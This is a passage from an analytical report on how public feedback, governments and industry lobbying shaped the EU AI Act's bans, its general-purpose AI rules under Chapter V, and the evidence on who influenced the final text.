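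It also noticed a gap in the proposal's definition of emotion recognition. The definition covered only systems that use "biometric data", which the proposal limited to data that can uniquely identify someone. Heart rate and skin response often cannot identify anyone, so a company could infer emotions from them without being subject to the rules. EDRi made the same point. The final Act dropped unique identification from its definition of biometric data, which closes most of this gap.

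### What business wanted

Companies reasonably complained that the first ban was unclear. According to Tech Monitor, techUK asked what "subliminal techniques" meant and what legal standard would apply. Businesses that use machine learning to target advertisements, such as Facebook, were especially keen to know. People can see an advertisement but usually not why it appeared at a particular moment, and the proposal did not make clear whether that counted as subliminal. A company that misinterpreted the ban could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

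This complaint conflicts with the proposal by the campaign groups Access Now and EDRi to delete the harm requirement. They argued that distorting people's behaviour without their knowledge is wrong even if it benefits them. That position is morally defensible, but if legislators had removed the harm requirement and left "subliminal" undefined, the scope of the ban would have depended almost entirely on its vaguest word.

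On biometrics, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed what it considered narrow exceptions for police. It thought human review, judicial supervision, clear policies, transparency and limits on data retention could effectively reduce the risks. Unlike EDRi, it did not discuss how these safeguards might fail or how knowing about the cameras affects people.

But industry was divided. The European AI Forum, which represents national AI associations, feared indiscriminate mass surveillance and called for a ban that covered recorded footage and had no exceptions based on the type of crime. The ban would have applied to public authorities and private actors working for them, so it apparently would not have covered a shop using facial recognition for its own purposes. The Forum's position was still closer to EDRi's than to the Chamber's.

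### What governments wrote in autumn 2021

Several governments shared techUK's worry about vagueness. In comments the Council of the EU collected, Poland said the terms were too vague for companies or authorities to apply, and asked for a definition of subliminal techniques. It noted that the threshold for consciously noticing something may vary from person to person. Denmark accepted bans where AI could cause serious, irreparable harm or would conflict with the law or fundamental rights, but found the categories very broad. Czechia wanted the Commission to show that existing law did not already cover these abuses.

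Poland wanted Article 5 to protect more kinds of vulnerable people and to cover economic harm. The Netherlands was still considering whether the article needed further measures to protect human rights.

Some governments wanted to limit the law's effect on policing and national security. France proposed adding statements that the law should allow AI to be used to protect the public and was not intended to stop security forces from adapting their tools to those of criminals. Malta worried that police would spend the time they saved with AI on justifying its use, though its example concerned the high-risk category rather than a ban. France and the Netherlands both asked for an explicit exclusion of national security. The Commission had told France that national security was inherently outside the law's scope, but French institutions feared that the EU's Court of Justice might disagree.

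The final Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Two governments with a seat in the negotiations asked for this, so they quite likely influenced it. The final recitals also include a statement that prisons are not publicly accessible places, which was a smaller but more distinctive request from France.

In November 2021, a Council compromise text expanded the purposes for which police could use live identification and let others use it on behalf of the police, according to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU*. The same month, 115 civil society organisations called for bans on emotion recognition and on remote biometric identification in public places, according to Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*.

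### From the general approach to the final Act

| Practice | Request by EDRi and others | Proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for everyone | Police ban with three exceptions | Police ban with wider exceptions | Ban for everyone | Police ban with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Ban | High-risk | High-risk | Ban, except court-approved searches after serious crimes | High-risk, with approval for police searches |
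| Emotion recognition | Ban | Mostly a duty to inform | Mostly a duty to inform | Ban in policing, borders, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting who will offend | Ban | High-risk | High-risk | Ban if based on profiling, traits or past behaviour | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Ban | Not covered | Not covered | Ban | Ban |
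| Social scoring | Ban for everyone | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone, with conditions | Ban for everyone, with conditions | Ban for everyone, with conditions |
| AI in migration control | Ban on uses that undermine asylum | Several uses high-risk | Several uses high-risk | Ban on emotion recognition; other uses high-risk | Several uses high-risk |

The Council's general approach moved partway towards the critics' position on social scoring and vulnerability. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the Council extended the social scoring ban to private actors and broadened the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups to include people in a particular social or economic situation. But it moved away from the critics on policing, by also allowing police to use live identification to protect critical infrastructure and to find suspects in other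 offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

Parliament's position of June 2023 was much closer to EDRi's, but many of its members had held such views before anyone submitted feedback. In March 2021, a month before the proposal, 116 of them signed a letter supporting bans on certain uses of AI. Parliament also took up the requests gradually. In April 2022, Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* welcomed a ban on predicting individual offending in the lead committees' draft report but criticised the lack of a ban on emotion recognition. Parliament had added that ban by June 2023, after much more campaigning, so the 2021 submissions were at most part of the cause.

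Negotiators dropped the full ban on live identification during the trilogue. In November 2023, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that Parliament was considering limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The final text is broadly consistent with such a trade, since Parliament obtained several new bans and governments kept live identification.

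The exceptions became narrower than in the proposal. *Recital 33*, as reproduced by the European Commission, sets the threshold for suspects at a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, and a list of 16 kinds of offence replaced the longer arrest warrant list. The new list omits counterfeiting money and forging documents, two of EDRi's examples of crimes that did not justify mass scanning. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system. In urgent cases they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The ban still covers only use, so companies may build and export the systems.

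The other bans contain similar compromises. Police may not predict that someone will offend based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, but they may if they also use other relevant evidence, and the ban does not cover predictions about places. The ban on emotion recognition does not apply to police or border guards, although EDRi had considered the technology particularly harmful in migration control because the people it is used on have so little power. The ban's exception for medical uses matches the position of the data protection authorities rather than that of Access Now. The final Act also bans using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, but not gender.

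The final Act's ban on manipulation requires "significant harm", which a recital extends to harm to financial interests, as Poland had wanted. The ban also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that are not subliminal. This widens the ban but does little to provide the clarity that some companies had asked for.

### The guidelines and the 2026 amendment

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. Slovakia and Czechia had asked for more guidance and concrete examples in 2021. The guidelines, which are not binding, explain for instance that a call centre may not track its employees' emotions from their voices, but that tracking customers' emotions falls outside the ban.

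Before writing its guidelines, the Commission held a consultation in late 2024 on the bans and the definition of AI. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, analysed nearly 400 replies for the Commission. Industry was by far the largest group, as in 2021, with 47.2 per cent of the replies, while citizens sent 5.74 per cent. The Commission published the CEPS analysis in May 2025, three months after the guidelines, so outsiders could not use it to influence them.

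In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority also asked for input on the emotion recognition ban. Respondents included EPIC (2024), an American privacy group that had contributed to EDRi's submission three years earlier.

EDRi and Access Now had also wanted a procedure for adding bans without a new law. The Act provides only for a yearly review of the list, and any addition still needs the approval of Parliament and the Council. The first addition came in 2026, when the regulation that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Access Now had warned in 2021 that labelling sexual deepfake videos as fake does not undo the damage to the women in them, but it had not proposed a ban. The ban was more likely a response to the scandal in early 2026 over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon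 Musk's company xAI, which users had been prompting to undress women in photographs.

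## General-purpose AI and the evidence on who influenced the law

The high-risk rules depended on a system's "intended purpose", which the proposal defined as the use that the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition works for a program built to rank job applicants but works badly for a large language model, which can both write advertisements and summarise medical notes, and whose maker may not have specified any particular use. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) likens regulating such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The proposal had no rules for such models beyond a recital stating that suppliers of components, including "pre-trained models", should cooperate with providers "as appropriate".

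### The gap that some respondents noticed

Clarke and colleagues, who wanted the Commission to be able to add new high-risk areas, also raised this problem. They mentioned GPT-3, a language model made by the American company OpenAI. Another company might fine-tune such a model (train it further on specialised examples) to make legal or healthcare decisions. They found it unclear whether the model's maker or the company that fine-tuned it would then have to meet the high-risk requirements.

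The second company might sell its version to courts to help judges research and apply the law, a use listed in Annex III. It would seem to be the provider, since it gave the tool its purpose and name. But the proposal required providers to examine their training data for possible bias, and this company would have seen only the examples it added. OpenAI has the rest of the data but could reply that it never intended GPT-3 for courts. Under the proposal, a company that changed the purpose of a high-risk system became its provider, but GPT-3 was not high-risk before the change. Clarke and colleagues warned of loopholes and urged the Commission to act before general-purpose systems became more dominant in the market, but they did not draft a clause to close the gap.

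The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a commentary on the paper, the institute pointed out that GPT-3 often linked Muslims to "shooting, bombs, murder and violence". Such a bias matters more in a general model than in a single-purpose one because every product built on the model may inherit it. The institute wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of a few stated purposes.

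A second commentary, also titled *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, objects that the possible misuses are endless. This is a fair objection to a demand for a "complete" assessment, but the proposal already required providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the institute was asking to extend an existing duty. Providers also don't need to foresee a customer's plans to find a bias that shows up in ordinary test sentences.

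### What developers and business groups asked for

Business groups also thought that developers could not know what their customers would do, but concluded that the customers should carry the duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the Act to make clear that a user who develops a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system must comply with the requirements. CIPL thought the definition of "provider" was too broad for an industry in which many organisations contribute to one system.

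Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021), a blog post about the company's submission, gave the example of a restaurant that uses one text-analysis service both to find praise in customer reviews and to scan job applications for keywords. Only the second use threatens anyone's rights, and the supplier often cannot see how a customer is using the service. Microsoft proposed adding a "deployer" role to the Act and placing accountability with whoever is closest to the people affected. It accepted that suppliers should still test their systems and be transparent about them.

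The Chamber's rule is flawed because the restaurant alone would have to comply, which would mean documenting and testing a service that it cannot inspect. Microsoft's version is more reasonable, but it leaves open how much the supplier would have to do.

In October 2021, two months after the feedback period ended, ten organisations, including CIPL and the technology trade association CCIA, repeated the business argument in the *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). They gave the example of an openly available tool for detecting deepfakes, which would become high-risk if the police decided to use it, even if its maker had not planned for that.

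Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 300 or so submissions raised general-purpose AI. It was not among the twelve topics that Năstasă and colleagues found, but there was no settled term for it at the time, and a Stanford paper introduced "foundation model" only after the comment page had closed. IBM's reported complaint concerned the definition of AI, and the best-documented statements from Google date from 2022 and 2023. Both companies may still have cared about the issue in 2021, because a developer that expected the proposal not to cover its models had good reason not to mention the omission.

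### From exclusion to Chapter V

The Commission initially saw no need for a rule on general-purpose AI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission considered a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated".

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, added an Article 52a. Under it, general-purpose systems would not fall under the Act "by themselves only", and anyone who gave one a regulated purpose would count as the provider. This closely matched what the U.S. Chamber had requested in August.

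France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. The New Statesman reported that the French plan would have required makers of general-purpose systems to document them and meet common standards. They would also have had to give information to companies further down the supply chain, as Google had suggested. According to Schyns, the minutes of a meeting on 17 May show that some governments welcomed the idea while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law altogether.

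The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published that month, asked for much more. The institute wanted an outside body to check every general-purpose system before sale, and the original developer to remain a provider even when another company adapted the system. It also borrowed an argument from the Dutch organisation ALLAI that exempting the developers, mostly large American companies, would leave small European businesses to make the systems compliant.

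Developers objected to the French plan. In a July 2022 paper that Schyns obtained, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to Czechia, which held the next presidency, saying that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose systems.

As a compromise, the Council's general approach of December 2022 would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses. The Commission would decide the details within 18 months of the law's entry into force. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council adopted this position, so its release cannot be the reason the Council took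 up the subject.

It did affect the debate in Parliament. In March 2023 the two lead members proposed classifying systems that generate complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. The conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. Parliament dropped the idea and in June adopted duties for foundation models instead. It defined these, much as the Stanford paper had, as models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Providers of all such models, whatever their size, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register the models. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

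France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding duties for foundation models. In October their officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly" rules, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In November the three governments proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled the dispute in the deal of 9 December.

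Chapter V of the final Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

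The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This number is commonly estimated as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments it was trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion values and was trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. OpenAI would therefore have only the basic duties for GPT-3, whose bias the Future of Life Institute had used as a warning, unless the Commission designated the model individually. OpenAI would have to document any methods for detecting bias, but Chapter V would not require it to remove the bias.

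The final Act also resolves the case described by Clarke and colleagues. The company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, as the Chamber wanted, and the original developer must supply information about the model. These rules are clearer than the proposal's, but the company is still responsible for a model it did not build.

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. They have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

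### What the lobbying records show

The most detailed evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Its counts are more reliable than its conclusions about what the lobbying caused, because it explains how it made the counts.

Schyns found 1,012 reported meetings on AI between members of Parliament and lobbyists up to mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent, about the same as business's share of the English documents in the 2021 feedback. Google had the most meetings, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14.

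Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. The group's press release gives this as 66 per cent of meetings "on the AI Act", but the researchers searched for any mention of AI, so some meetings may have been about other matters. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

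These figures are incomplete because most members of Parliament did not have to report meetings, and none of their assistants did, although assistants do much of the drafting. Some members reported meetings only after Schyns contacted them. A later statement, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), gives 78 per cent for the Commission instead of 86 or 87, but its wording refers to the share of officials who met industry, not the share of meetings. The imbalance in access is large by either measure, but it does not show how much industry influenced the law.

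The documents the group obtained under freedom of information laws are more useful because they show what companies wanted. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with the three institutions' texts side by side and its own suggestions in a fourth column. The final Act matches some of the requests in *Byte by byte* but not others.

| Request during the 2023 trilogue | Company | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
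| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Rejected: providers must publish a summary of training content |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Accepted: providers may run the required evaluations themselves |
| Exempt models not placed on the market | Microsoft | Mostly accepted |
| Replace reporting on environmental impact with energy efficiency | Microsoft | Partly accepted: documentation covers energy consumption |
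| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Rejected: people must also know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious |
| Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Google | Mostly rejected: all models have basic duties, and the most capable have more, whatever their use |

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in 2024 that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI, apart from a few transparency duties. That is roughly right for models below the threshold, but it leaves out the duties for those above it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with the German group LobbyControl, makes the stronger point that the 2023 deal left important safeguards to the voluntary code of practice. Companies could therefore lobby again over what the duties meant in practice.

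The group also attributed the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to lobbying, and had some evidence. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with the German government between June and November 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the French start-up Mistral AI while sitting on a government committee on generative AI. But France and Germany also wanted AI companies of their own and might have opposed strict rules without much persuasion. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of the United States by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. Showing capture in this sense requires evidence that industry changed the outcome and that the public was worse off as a result, and meeting counts don't establish either.

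### Two student theses

In the Leiden master's thesis on the 2020 consultation, Lake compared texts instead. Lake used fixed rules to pick out sentences in 326 position papers that expressed a policy belief, and assigned each sentence to a theme such as innovation or oversight. This produced a profile of how much weight each paper gave to each theme. Lake used the same rules to profile the 2020 White Paper and the final Act.

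Lake sorted the papers into six groups and used cosine similarity to compare each group's profile with those of the White Paper and the Act. For profiles *A* and *B*, cosine similarity is *A*·*B* / (|*A*| × |*B*|), which equals 1 when both give the themes the same relative weight, regardless of length. The group most concerned with regulatory design had the smallest drop in similarity from the White Paper to the Act. The groups focused on innovation and on industry's concerns had the largest drops, and the rights-oriented group was in between.

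Lake's explanation is "institutional filtering", meaning that EU lawmaking favours requests that officials can turn into enforceable duties, whoever makes them, and drops broad appeals to ethics or competitiveness. The results count against the simple claim that the richest lobby wins. But a law will always contain more about procedures and authorities than a policy paper does, so some of the pattern would appear even if nobody had responded to the consultation. The method also measures which themes a paper emphasised, not what it proposed doing about them. Companies were among the most prominent members of the group that fared best, but a company in that group could still have lost on the clauses it cared about. Lake acknowledges that the comparison cannot show what caused the changes.

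The 10^25 threshold fits Lake's explanation, because a regulator can check a number more easily than an assessment of every possible use, but it fits a lobbying explanation equally well, because it spares most developers the stricter duties.

*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's dissertation at ISCTE in Lisbon, examines how five large American technology companies lobbied the Council. It assumes that they influenced the law, so it may help explain their methods but cannot test whether they succeeded.

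### Why a match is weak evidence

The 2021 submissions cannot by themselves explain why the text changed from one version to the next, because they stayed the same throughout. If the Council had kept Slovenia's text, the U.S. Chamber would appear to have been the most influential respondent, whereas Parliament's text of June 2023 would suggest that the Future of Life Institute had succeeded.

As with the bans, so many people asked for the same things that no one can credit a single submission with influencing the law. The Future of Life Institute repeated its case in 2022 and again during the trilogue, in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). In April 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject widely known, the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* made a similar demand and had more than 50 signatories.

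Companies could also approach the Commission directly while the comment page was open. Schyns reproduces an email exchange of 26 April 2021, the day the feedback period began, in which Microsoft asked the Commission for a meeting about the proposal. In July, Microsoft discussed the proposal with Roberto Viola, who headed the department responsible for the draft. Even if someone could prove that Microsoft had changed the Commission's mind, its written submission might not have been the reason.

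Shared wording was the best sign of influence in the Dutch requests on schools, but it can also mislead. The final Act uses Microsoft's word "deployer", which Parliament adopted in 2023, but the term was not unique to Microsoft. Clarke and colleagues suggested that the public database might one day include the computational resources used to develop and train a system. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document such resources, but the match is not distinctive, because the researchers took their wording almost verbatim from Annex IV of the Commission's original proposal.

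A dated draft that adopted an outsider's wording soon after a meeting would be much stronger evidence, especially if minutes recorded where the wording came from. Governments had reason to welcome wording from outsiders. In comments the Council of the EU collected in autumn 2021, Slovakia complained that the short deadline and the number of articles had left it unable to prepare drafting suggestions. But diplomats in the Council did not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, so no public list of meetings exists to compare with the drafts.
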